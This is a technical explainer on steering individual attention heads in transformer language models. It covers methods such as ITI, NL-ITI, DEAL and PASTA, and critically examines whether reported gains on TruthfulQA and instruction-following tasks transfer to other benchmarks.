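# Steering attention heads to improve a model's abilities, and whether the gains carry over to other tasks

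## What attention heads do, how they can be changed, and what counts as transfer

Attention heads are small computing units inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each head gathers information from other parts of the text and passes it on. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 heads, and CodeLlama-7b, a later model for writing code, has 1,024 (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025, *Failure by Interference*). Steering a head means changing its output while the model runs, in order to change the model's behaviour. The weights, the numbers learned in training, usually stay the same.

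If a model relies mostly on a few heads for arithmetic, for example, strengthening them might be an easy way to improve its arithmetic. Whether the same change seems to help with other tasks depends a good deal on what the experimenter tested and what they compared the results with.

### Inside a layer

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at a token is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with every component reading from it and adding a result back. The components in each layer are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer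 perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

At a given token, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream. It also computes a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives each of these tokens a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight. The model then multiplies the head output by a matrix called the output projection, which brings it to the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head output commonly has 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream has hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

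In a toy example, a head with only two numbers per vector processes the text "7 + 5" as three tokens. At the last token, the attention weights are 0.6 on "7", 0.3 on "+" and 0.1 on "5", and the corresponding value vectors are (5, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 0). The head's output is the weighted sum 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 10) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (4, 3).

Write x for the stream that enters a layer, z for a head output and O for that head's output projection. For a layer with n heads, the attention step is one line:

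x′ = x + O₁z₁ + O₂z₂ + … + Oₙzₙ

The MLP reads x′ and adds its own output. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each component reads the stream.) Code usually joins the head outputs into one long vector instead and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as the formula, because the large matrix splits into one block per head.

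A single head can be steered because the heads' terms are summed, so changing z₂ leaves every other head's term in that layer unchanged. Later layers read the altered stream, however, and the effects spread in ways the formula does not predict. Newer designs mostly keep this structure. Llama 3, for instance, uses grouped-query attention, one of the variants listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Several heads share keys and values in this design, but each still has its own query and output.

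### Four ways to change a head

Adding a direction means adding a vector to the head output, often one computed from the difference between two averages. Suppose the toy head's output averages (3, 4) on sums that the model gets right and (3, −1) on sums that it gets wrong. The difference is (0, 5), or (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. With a steering strength α of 2, the head output moves from (4, 3) to (4, 5). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measure α in standard deviations of the head's outputs along the direction, so the same α changes a head's output more if its outputs vary more along that direction.

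A fixed push has the drawback of moving the head output by the same amount whatever the input. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) makes the push depend on the input instead. Its method measures how far the head output lies from its average along the steering direction, and enlarges that deviation. If the toy head's second number tends to be high for "left" and low for "right", with an average of 2, then at α = 2 the method turns a 3 into a 5 and a 1 into a −1. A fixed push of 2 would turn the 1 into a 3, on the wrong side of the average.

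Scaling multiplies the head's output by a factor. A factor of 1.5 turns (4, 3) into (6, 4.5), and because the output projection is linear, the head's contribution to the residual stream also grows by half. Scaling needs no steering direction, so it is useful for tasks like the one Rai and colleagues study, choosing how many brackets to close, which has several possible answers and no obvious direction to steer in. It also amplifies everything the head produces, including its mistakes.

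Reweighting changes where the head attends without changing the value vectors, typically by adding a number (a bias) to some of the scores before the softmax. Adding 1.79 to the score of "5" multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about six, so the proportions change from 0.6 : 0.3 : 0.1 to 0.6 : 0.3 : 0.6. The softmax rescales these to weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1, and the head output goes from (4, 3) to (6, 2). Because the total stays at 1, the other tokens lose whatever weight "5" gains, as *Inherited Heads* (2026) also points out. The head may have needed some of those tokens. With a very large bias, such as the 10,000 that Kadir and Sonntag (2026) use in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, practically all the weight lands on the favoured tokens. The toy head would then output (10, 0), which is the value vector of "5".

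Ablation removes a head's contribution. Zero ablation replaces (4, 3) with (0, 0). Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many examples, perhaps (3, 2), which keeps the typical contribution and discards only what depended on this input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a head. Zero ablation can also give later layers a stream unlike any that occurred in training. Researchers mostly use ablation to test whether a head matters, but removing a head that pushes towards wrong answers may also improve the model.

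### Choosing the heads

The least demanding method is the probe, a simple classifier that uses a head's output to predict something about the example, such as whether its answer is true. Li and colleagues train one probe per head on four fifths of their labelled examples, rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth, and steer the highest-ranked heads.

A good probe score shows that the head output contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, suppose the toy head's second number perfectly records whether a sum needs a carry, but the output projection multiplies that number by zero. The probe would be right every time, yet nothing about the carry would leave the head. Barez and colleagues note that in real models, a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses, or it may rely on a correlated property,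 such as telling parts of speech apart by how common the words are. A component can also matter to the answer even though a simple probe reads little from it, as the title of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) indicates.

Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses a head's output. The experimenter runs the model on "7 + 5 =" and saves a head's output, then runs it on "7 + 2 =" with the saved output in place of the head's own. Experimenters usually measure the effect as the difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If the logit for "12" minus the logit for "9" is +4 in the first run, −4 in the second run without patching, and −2 with patching, the head's output has moved the difference a quarter of the way to its value in the first run. Copying from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether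 the head's output is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on that output, and the two tests can give different results.

Patching has limits too. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the 5 for a 2 can find heads that carry the second number, but will miss heads that detect that the task is addition, since both prompts involve addition. They also describe backup heads, which take over part of another head's job when that head stops doing it, making it look less important than it is. Patching also usually tests one head at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue that this cannot in general show whether a head that moves the logit gap by 0.5 would still do so after a change to an earlier head. This matters for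 steering because most interventions change several heads at once.

A third method measures how much a head directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The model gets its final scores by multiplying the last residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the scores are too, with one term per head (as before, normalisation complicates this a little). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Multiplying one head's contribution by the unembedding matrix therefore shows which tokens it raises. On "7 + 5 =", a head might add 2.1 to the score of "12" and 0.8 to that of "13". Rai and colleagues count a head as correct on a prompt if it scores the right token at least as high as every listed wrong one. This misses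 heads that work indirectly, by supplying something that a later layer needs. Barez and colleagues add that vectors in the middle of a model may not be in the right format for the unembedding matrix.

Learning scaling factors takes more effort. The experimenter attaches a multiplier to every head, sets them all to 1, freezes the model's weights and trains only the multipliers on examples of the task, often with a penalty that keeps most of them near 1. The experimenter then selects the heads whose multipliers changed most, and can also use the trained multipliers as the intervention. Because the multipliers are trained together, this method can find combinations of heads that one-at-a-time methods miss, but it can just as easily pick up quirks that the training examples share.

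The head may not be the right unit to select, though all of these methods assume it is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) and *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* both deal with computations spread over several heads, and ranking heads individually could easily select some of the heads in such a group and leave out the rest.

### What counts as transfer

Suppose an experimenter wants to improve the arithmetic of a model that gets 60% of two-digit additions right. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The dataset holds 2,000 sums, all in the form "47 + 38 =". The experimenter uses 1,200 of them to pick twelve heads, compute a steering direction for each, and choose a value of α.

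The in-domain test uses the other 800 sums. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, so the intervention does more than fit the sums used to create it. But all 2,000 sums share a layout, and the gain might come from that. Perhaps the steered model just replies more often with a bare number instead of a sentence that the grading script marks wrong. Some experiments omit even this test. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models reason about other people's beliefs, uses the same prompts to fit and evaluate its within-task steering.

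To test near transfer, the experimenter keeps the same heads, directions and α and applies them to a new dataset that requires the same ability, such as word problems in which Anna has 47 stamps and buys 38 more. If accuracy rises from 50% to 57%, the intervention also improves addition in another form, and the layout explanation becomes much less plausible.

Far transfer is a gain from the same unchanged intervention on a task that calls for a different ability. For example, accuracy might rise from 40% to 46% on puzzles about who sits next to whom, with no numbers in them. This would be more surprising than near transfer. It might mean that the twelve heads do something general, like keeping track of intermediate results, or that steering changed something shallow that raises scores on both tests, such as the length of the answer. There is no sharp line between near and far transfer. Subtraction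 falls somewhere in the middle, and a result on it is easier to judge if the experimenter says what the two tasks have in common.

A side-effect test checks only whether steering has damaged the model's other abilities. Suppose a model scores 70% on a history quiz before steering and 70% again afterward. It passes the test, but nothing has transferred, because the model has not improved at anything new. The quiz could also easily miss a real loss of two points, since with 200 questions a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points.

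Now suppose the experimenter uses 500 multiplication problems to choose new heads and new directions, and accuracy on multiplication rises from 30% to 42%. This is refitting, and it shows that the method works for multiplication too, but it gives no evidence about the twelve addition heads. Refitting can also be partial, which makes it harder to spot. An experimenter may keep the heads and directions but tune α again on the new task. The theory-of-mind study scales each direction to a length that it measures on the target task. A gain can then show that the heads or the direction carried over, but not that the original intervention would have worked unchanged.

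### Random heads and better prompts

A random-head control tests whether the choice of heads matters by applying the same procedure to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. If twelve random heads also lift addition by 15 points, the selection method contributed nothing, and the gain probably comes from steering the model at all. Kadir and Sonntag recommend using many random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, because results may vary widely between random sets. They then rank the chosen set among the random ones. If 4 of 99 random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05. For a fair comparison, the steering strength must also be tuned for the random sets. *ChainSearch* (2026) does this separately on validation data, as it does for the selected heads.

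Steering random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters. To test the direction, the experimenter can keep the chosen heads and push them along random vectors of the same length, or shuffle the fitted directions among them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a random push can itself affect the model, so the experimenter still needs to compare results with the unsteered model. Each control is needed on the transfer task as well as the original one, because a six-point gain on the seating puzzles is little evidence that the choice of heads matters if steering random heads gives a five-point gain.

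The prompt baseline helps show whether steering adds an ability or brings out one the model already had, which is called elicitation. Suppose that adding "work it out column by column" to the question raises the unsteered model's score from 60% to 78%. Then the model could already add better than its first score suggested, and steering that reaches 75% is most likely elicitation. Elicitation can still be useful, because steering takes up no room in the prompt and may combine with prompting. Li and colleagues therefore test few-shot prompting (placing solved examples ahead of the question) both with and without their intervention. The baseline also matters for far transfer, since an instruction to take more care might improve both the sums and the seating puzzles, and steering might do much the same thing without the instruction. If no prompt matches the steered model, that is some evidence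 that steering added an ability, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the experimenter searched for prompts.

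## Shifting heads toward truthful answers

Much later work on steering heads builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, or uses it as a comparison. Other researchers have since used its rule for mathematics and for models that read images. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple probe on the model's activations could distinguish true answers from false ones much more often than the model gave true answers itself, a gap they put at 40%. ITI tries to close this gap by pushing some of the heads toward the outputs they produce on true answers.

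### How the shift works

TruthfulQA lists several true and several false answers for each question, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs. Li and colleagues train their probes on the head outputs at the last token of each pair. Probes on many of the 1,024 heads do no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, is right 83.3% of the time.

For each of the K heads with the most accurate probes, the steering direction θ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ is σ, and at every token that the model generates, ITI adds ασθ to the head output. With σ = 0.2 and α = 15, for example, the head output moves by 3 units. In the notation used earlier, the attention step of a steered layer is

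x′ = x + Σ Oₕ(zₕ + ασₕθₕ)

where the sum runs over all the heads in the layer, and θₕ is zero for the heads that ITI leaves alone. Multiplying out the bracket gives

x′ = x + Σ Oₕzₕ + α Σ σₕOₕθₕ

The first two terms are the ordinary attention step. The last term is the same vector for every token of every prompt, because α, σ, θ and O are all fixed after fitting. However many heads ITI steers in a layer, it adds a single constant vector to the residual stream at that layer. A developer can store this vector in the model as a bias (a fixed vector added after the output projection), and steering then adds almost no computation.

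Like any fixed push, the constant takes no account of the head's current output. In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that steering an early layer also changes the input to heads in later layers, whose probes and directions come from the unsteered model. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adds that a uniform push may spoil answers that were already correct.

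### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tried various values of K and α on a small part of the dataset and chose K = 48 and α = 15. Their main measure is the share of answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative, as judged by two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. They include the second factor because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. In the multiple-choice version, the model writes nothing and scores a point if it gives a true answer from the list a higher probability than any of the false ones.

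The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5% of the questions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting + ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

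ITI and few-shot prompting produce nearly the same share of truthful answers. The six-point difference in the combined score comes almost entirely from informativeness. Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 89% of the answers were informative under ITI, compared with 97% for the unchanged model and 100% with prompting. Few-shot prompting therefore brings out at least as much truthfulness as steering does, so ITI seems to elicit an ability this model already has. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting adds another two points over prompting alone.

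The gains were larger on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues fitted ITI on half the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. These are the paper's best-known numbers, but they come from about ten times as much data as those in the table above and have no few-shot baseline for comparison.

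The gain depends on the direction of the shift. On LLaMA-7B, with the same two halves and α tuned separately for each direction, the difference between the averages raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while random directions reached only 31.2%. The direction the probe learned reached only 34.8%, so the direction that best separates true answers from false ones can still be fairly poor for producing true ones.

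Steering every head scored at most 35.4% (at an α of 5), which was worse than steering a selection. This shows that steering fewer heads helps, but not that the heads with the best probes are the right ones to steer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that on Alpaca by comparing the 16 heads with the best probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads, over a range of steering strengths. The heads with the best probes did clearly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

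However, the probes seem to find heads for which ITI's method works, rather than a special place where the model stores truth. ITI computes its directions from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe probably also gets a noisy direction. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced ITI's directions with edits trained to favour true answers. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as those chosen by probing, as did 5 of the 24 single heads they tried. None of those 5 had an accurate probe.

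### Truthfulness against informativeness

As α grows, LLaMA-7B answers more questions with "I have no comment". A model that replied this way to everything would get a perfect score for truthfulness, but the reply is not informative. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness therefore rises with α at first and then falls. Li and colleagues suggest that users set α high if they are very worried about false answers, and keep it more moderate if they also want helpful ones. Steering raised Vicuna's share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but lowered its share of informative answers from about 93% to 84%.

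Methods that don't change attention heads can have the same problem. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested contrastive decoding, which changes next-token probabilities instead. As its strength increased, informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend, so past some point the extra strength only made the model more cautious.

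A gain in truthfulness alone is thus hard to interpret, because the model might be correcting a misconception it used to repeat or only declining to answer.

### Other datasets, with nothing refitted

To test transfer, Li and colleagues kept the heads, directions and strength from TruthfulQA and ran LLaMA-7B on three other datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU contains exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

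| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

All three are multiple-choice scores, but Natural Questions and TriviaQA do not come with false options, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the most plausible-sounding false answer it could for each question. The model scores a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than GPT-4's false one.

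With two options, guessing gets 50%. LLaMA-7B starts below that on Natural Questions, presumably because many of GPT-4's false answers sound likelier than the true ones. ITI raises the score by 4.7 points, to roughly 50%. Over 3,610 questions, that gain is too large to be noise, so the steering did move the probabilities in the right direction. On TriviaQA there was little room to improve, and the 1.5-point gain removes about one error in seven.

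For the transfer datasets, Li and colleagues report only multiple-choice scores, which also don't measure what the model would write. The model may assign the true answer a higher probability than GPT-4's false one but give both very low probabilities, in which case it would write something else, perhaps another falsehood. On TruthfulQA itself, ITI added 13 points to the combined score for written answers but 0.2 points in multiple choice.

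Another problem is that the contrast between true and false options may be rather similar to the one in TruthfulQA, even though the questions are new. The steering directions come from the contrast between TruthfulQA's true answers and its plausible false ones, and GPT-4 also had instructions to write plausible falsehoods. Some of the gain could come from a difference in style between the two kinds of answer. This is near transfer, and the two tasks may be more alike than the dataset names suggest.

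MMLU has its own false options, so the objection does not apply there. Its questions on mathematics or law have little to do with popular misconceptions, which would make the gain of 4.4 points the most surprising of the three. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger because MMLU's format resembles TruthfulQA's. They did not test random directions or a better prompt on any of the three datasets, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the truthful direction. Later attempts to reproduce the MMLU gain have mostly found a smaller one.

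### Non-linear probes

In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) changed how ITI finds its heads and directions. Their method, NL-ITI, replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. It also averages a head's output over the last few tokens of an answer instead of using only the last one. Averaging over four tokens worked best for the probes, and six worked best for the directions.

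On TruthfulQA, with a few-shot prompt, the multiple-choice accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B was 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with ordinary ITI and 50.2% with NL-ITI. Each of NL-ITI's two changes helped on its own, but less than both together. Using several tokens with the old probes gave 43.0%, and using one token with the new probes gave 40.8%.

The gains elsewhere were much smaller. Hoscilowicz and colleagues used ARC and OpenBookQA, which are mostly school science questions, and MMLU.

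| Dataset | LLaMA-2-7B | ITI | NL-ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| MMLU | 38.5% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 27.3% | 30.5% | 33.9% |

NL-ITI gains between two and seven points on questions that are more about knowledge and reasoning than misconceptions. Ordinary ITI gains only on OpenBookQA, without the improvement on MMLU that Li and colleagues found.

However, Hoscilowicz and colleagues probably did not use the same intervention on every benchmark. The paper also reports how far steering moves the model's predictions on a fixed collection of web text, measured as KL divergence. This value should not depend on which benchmark the model takes afterwards, but for ITI it is 0.12 in the ARC row, 0.04 in the MMLU row and 0.40 in the OpenBookQA row, and NL-ITI's values differ as well. Most likely, they chose the steering strength or the number of heads again for each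 benchmark, which would be partial refitting. In that case, ITI barely changed the model's predictions in the MMLU test, which could by itself explain why it had no effect there.

### DEAL and its cross-domain tests

*DEAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for disentangling transformer head activations, uses a more elaborate way of choosing heads. The group later reworked the paper as *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which has the fuller results. The method is based on the idea that a head's output mixes many kinds of information, and that a linear probe may miss the part that concerns truthfulness.

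Each head gets its own small network, which compresses the head's output, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of 32 stored vectors, so that the output becomes a list of eight code numbers. Training rewards lists from which the network can rebuild the original output, and it also pulls together the codes of answers with the same label. In the later version, two small sequence models then learn which lists are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The head's score is the probability that these models give a randomly chosen true answer a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one.

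Zhan and colleagues steer the 48 heads with the highest scores. They compute the directions as ITI does, and steer heads with lower scores slightly less strongly. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their models, these heads hardly overlap with the 48 that linear probes select. The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, with the baselines from the later version.

| Model | No steering | ITI | ITI with DEAL's heads |
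|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

The paper's headline result is a relative improvement over ITI of up to 81.5%. This figure comes from the last row, where accuracy rises from 24.5% with ITI to 44.4% with the paper's method. But ITI had sharply lowered that model's accuracy, and the gain over no steering is only 4.2 points. Across the seven models, the gain over no steering ranges from about 3 to 12 points, which is still consistent and better than ITI's result.

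Too strong a push also does harm unrelated to refusing to answer. In a separate series of runs on Llama2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues raised the strength of ITI step by step. Multiple-choice accuracy peaked at 35.2% and then fell to 21.9%, well below that of the unsteered model. A model cannot reply "no comment" to a multiple-choice question, so the push must have made it worse at ranking the answers.

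The trade-off with informativeness may be avoidable, though. When GPT-5 mini judged written answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, steering with DEAL's heads raised truthful answers from 33% to 78% and informative ones from 5% to 28%. The starting figure of 5% is so low because the judge was instructed to count correct but terse replies as uninformative. ITI raised truthful answers to 55% but informative ones only to 6%.

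For the cross-domain tests, Zhan and colleagues took the heads chosen on TruthfulQA and reused them on two other datasets without further tuning. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story and works out how two people are related. MQuAKE's questions require chaining several facts. The researchers used no training or validation examples from either dataset, so the directions and the strength presumably came from TruthfulQA too. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

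| Dataset (Llama2-7B-Chat) | No steering | ITI | ITI with DEAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 38.0% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| MQuAKE | 21.0% | 30.4% | 36.4% |

(Offsets that the experimenters trained, instead of computing them from averages, scored higher still on both.)

These gains are larger than any in Li and colleagues' transfer test, and they were measured on answers that the model writes. Zhan and colleagues describe the tests as cross-domain truthfulness, but working out that two people are great-aunt and nephew, as in CLUTRR, does not involve resisting a misconception. If the CLUTRR gain comes from better reasoning, it is far transfer.

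Steering could raise both exact-match scores without improving Llama2-7B-Chat's reasoning if it only made the answers more direct, as with the bare numbers in the addition example. Prompting for the bare answer or steering random heads would test this, but the comparison includes neither. Ordinary ITI also accounts for well over half of the gain on each dataset, so most of the gain does not depend on DEAL's way of choosing heads.

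### Reruns on newer models

Several groups have rerun ITI as a baseline for their own methods. They have little reason to tune ITI as carefully as their own methods, so a poor score for ITI is weaker evidence than a good one.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) made the widest of these comparisons in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They tuned every method for performance on the target task and measured MMLU separately to check for side effects.

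| Model | Truthful × informative | With ITI | MMLU | With ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 82.8% | 83.0% |

ITI helps two of the four models, though by much less than the doubling on Alpaca, and slightly hurts the other two. Llama-3-8B shows the familiar trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, with truthful answers rising from 47% to 59% and informative ones falling from 97% to 90%.

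Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI failed on the smaller Qwen models because of grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values. But Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B also use it, and ITI improved both. Grouped-query attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the improvements were measured on written answers and the failures on multiple choice.

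MMLU scores rise by 0.2 to 2.5 points, mostly within the spread between repeated runs, so there is no sign of harmful side effects from ITI on this test and only weak evidence that its gains carry over to other tasks. But when Skifstad and colleagues used ITI to reduce toxic language instead, MMLU scores fell by three to four points on the first three models.

Sun found no benefit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the best ITI setting scored 56%, against 58% without steering. This is weak evidence against the method because the test used only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of several points, and the largest α Sun tried was 5, a third of what Li and colleagues used.

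Sun's results on prompts and judges are more useful. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions, so a prompt did more than steering on this newer model too. Sun also had three judge models score the same set of unsteered answers. Llama-3.3-70B marked 61% of them as both truthful and informative, Qwen-235B marked 51%, and GPT-6 Astra marked 39%. Changing the judge thus moved the score by more than most of the steering gains on these newer models. It can also turn a gain into a loss. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and fell by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra.

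## Redirecting heads to marked parts of the text

ITI adds the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt. The Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach (PASTA) instead changes which tokens selected heads attend to, and leaves their value vectors alone. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* so that users could emphasise part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. The user marks some tokens, such as an instruction at the end of a long passage, and the selected heads then give those tokens most of their attention. Because the heads' output depends on the content of the marked text, the same heads could help with quite different tasks, provided that someone marks the right text each time.

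### How the weights move

If a head gives a token the attention weight a, PASTA changes it to

a′ = a / C for a marked token

a′ = αa / C for an unmarked token

where C is the total weight on marked tokens plus α times the total weight on unmarked ones. Dividing by C makes the weights add up to 1 again. Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means stronger steering, the reverse of ITI's α. Zhang and colleagues use 0.01.

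The toy head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on "7", "+" and "5". If the user marks "5", the other two weights shrink to 0.006 and 0.003, so C is 0.109. Dividing by C gives final weights of 0.055, 0.028 and 0.917. The head's output changes from (4, 3) to about (9.4, 0.3), which is close to the value vector of "5".

In a longer prompt, a head might give an instruction only 1% of its attention. Marking the instruction raises that share to about 50%, and raises a 10% share to 92%. Zhang and colleagues multiply the weights instead of adding a large constant because multiplying keeps the proportions among the marked tokens the same. They advise against setting α to 0, because the steered heads would then give no attention to the rest of the prompt.

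### Choosing heads on several tasks

PASTA ranks heads by the effect of steering them rather than by probe accuracy. Zhang and colleagues steer each head in the model, one at a time, and measure the model's performance on 1,000 training examples from a task. They rank the heads by the results, repeat this for each task, and keep only the heads that rank in the top k on every task. In LLaMA-7B, setting k to 300, 400 or 500 leaves 25, 53 or 86 of the 1,024 heads.

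*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) estimates that this takes over a million forward passes for one task on Llama-3.1-8B, and its comparison instead runs PASTA with only about ten examples per task. Fewer than 1,000 examples may be enough, though. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same result with 200 on one of their tasks.

The size of the overlap indicates that the tasks share useful heads in LLaMA-7B, but hardly any more than chance would give in GPT-J. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 of LLaMA-7B's heads would make the top 400 on all four tasks, but 53 did. GPT-J, the other model in the study, has 448 heads. Chance would put about 90 of them in the top 300 on all four tasks, and the actual number was 111. For the top 350, chance would give about 167, and the actual number was 153.

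### Results on a task left out of the profiling

Zhang and colleagues used four tasks, each with 5,000 test examples:

- **JSON formatting.** The model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The marked text is the instruction.
- **Changing pronouns.** The model rewrites a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The marked text is again the instruction.
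- **Identifying an occupation.** The model picks the person's occupation from 28 options. The marked text is the first sentence of the biography, which mentions it.
- **Accepting a new fact.** The prompt gives an old fact and a newer one that replaces it, and the model should give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The marked text is the new fact.

The PASTA paper tests each task twice, once with heads profiled on all four tasks and once with heads profiled only on the other three. The results for LLaMA-7B are below.

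| Measure | No steering | Few-shot prompting | Heads from the other three tasks | Heads from all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, valid format | 60.0% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
| JSON, correct occupation | 54.9% | 73.6% | 49.1% | 85.1% |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8% | 59.1% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Occupation identified | 87.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| New fact accepted | 58.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

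The paper highlights an average gain of 22 points over few-shot prompting, which comes from the last column. The gain is about 12 points when the test task is left out of the profiling. This is still large, and it shows that heads chosen on some tasks can help on another.

The JSON result is more mixed when judged on accuracy as well as format. Among LLaMA-7B's valid JSON answers, about 92% contained the right occupation without steering, but 56% did when heads from the other three tasks were steered. The steered heads attended more to the instruction, which asks for JSON, and less to the biography, which contains the answer. In the two tasks where steering succeeded most easily, identifying the occupation and accepting the new fact, the marked text itself contains the answer.

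GPT-J shows the same pattern more sharply. Steering heads chosen on the other tasks raised its score for accepting the new fact from 42.1% to 99.5%, but raised its share of valid JSON outputs only from 28.8% to 46.7%. Rewording the JSON prompt and moving the instruction to the front gave 63.3% without steering. Profiling on all four tasks raised valid JSON to 91.5%, but only 18.6% of the answers then had the right occupation, fewer than without steering. That run steered 153 heads, a third of the model's total.

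GPT-J's pronoun score also rose, from 39.9% to 91.6%, when the steered heads came from the other tasks. However, the text became much more repetitive. Its fluency score, which measures the variety of word pairs and triples, fell from 5.9 to 3.0, the lowest score Zhang and colleagues accept. A model that repeats itself may have fewer pronouns to get wrong, so some of this gain is doubtful.

The transfer is also narrower than it would be across four unrelated tasks. Three of the tasks use the same collection of biographies, and all four reward the model for using the marked text, so this is closer to near transfer than to far transfer. Zhang and colleagues also chose the number of heads separately for each task using validation data. If they did this for the left-out tasks too, they partly refitted the method to those tasks.

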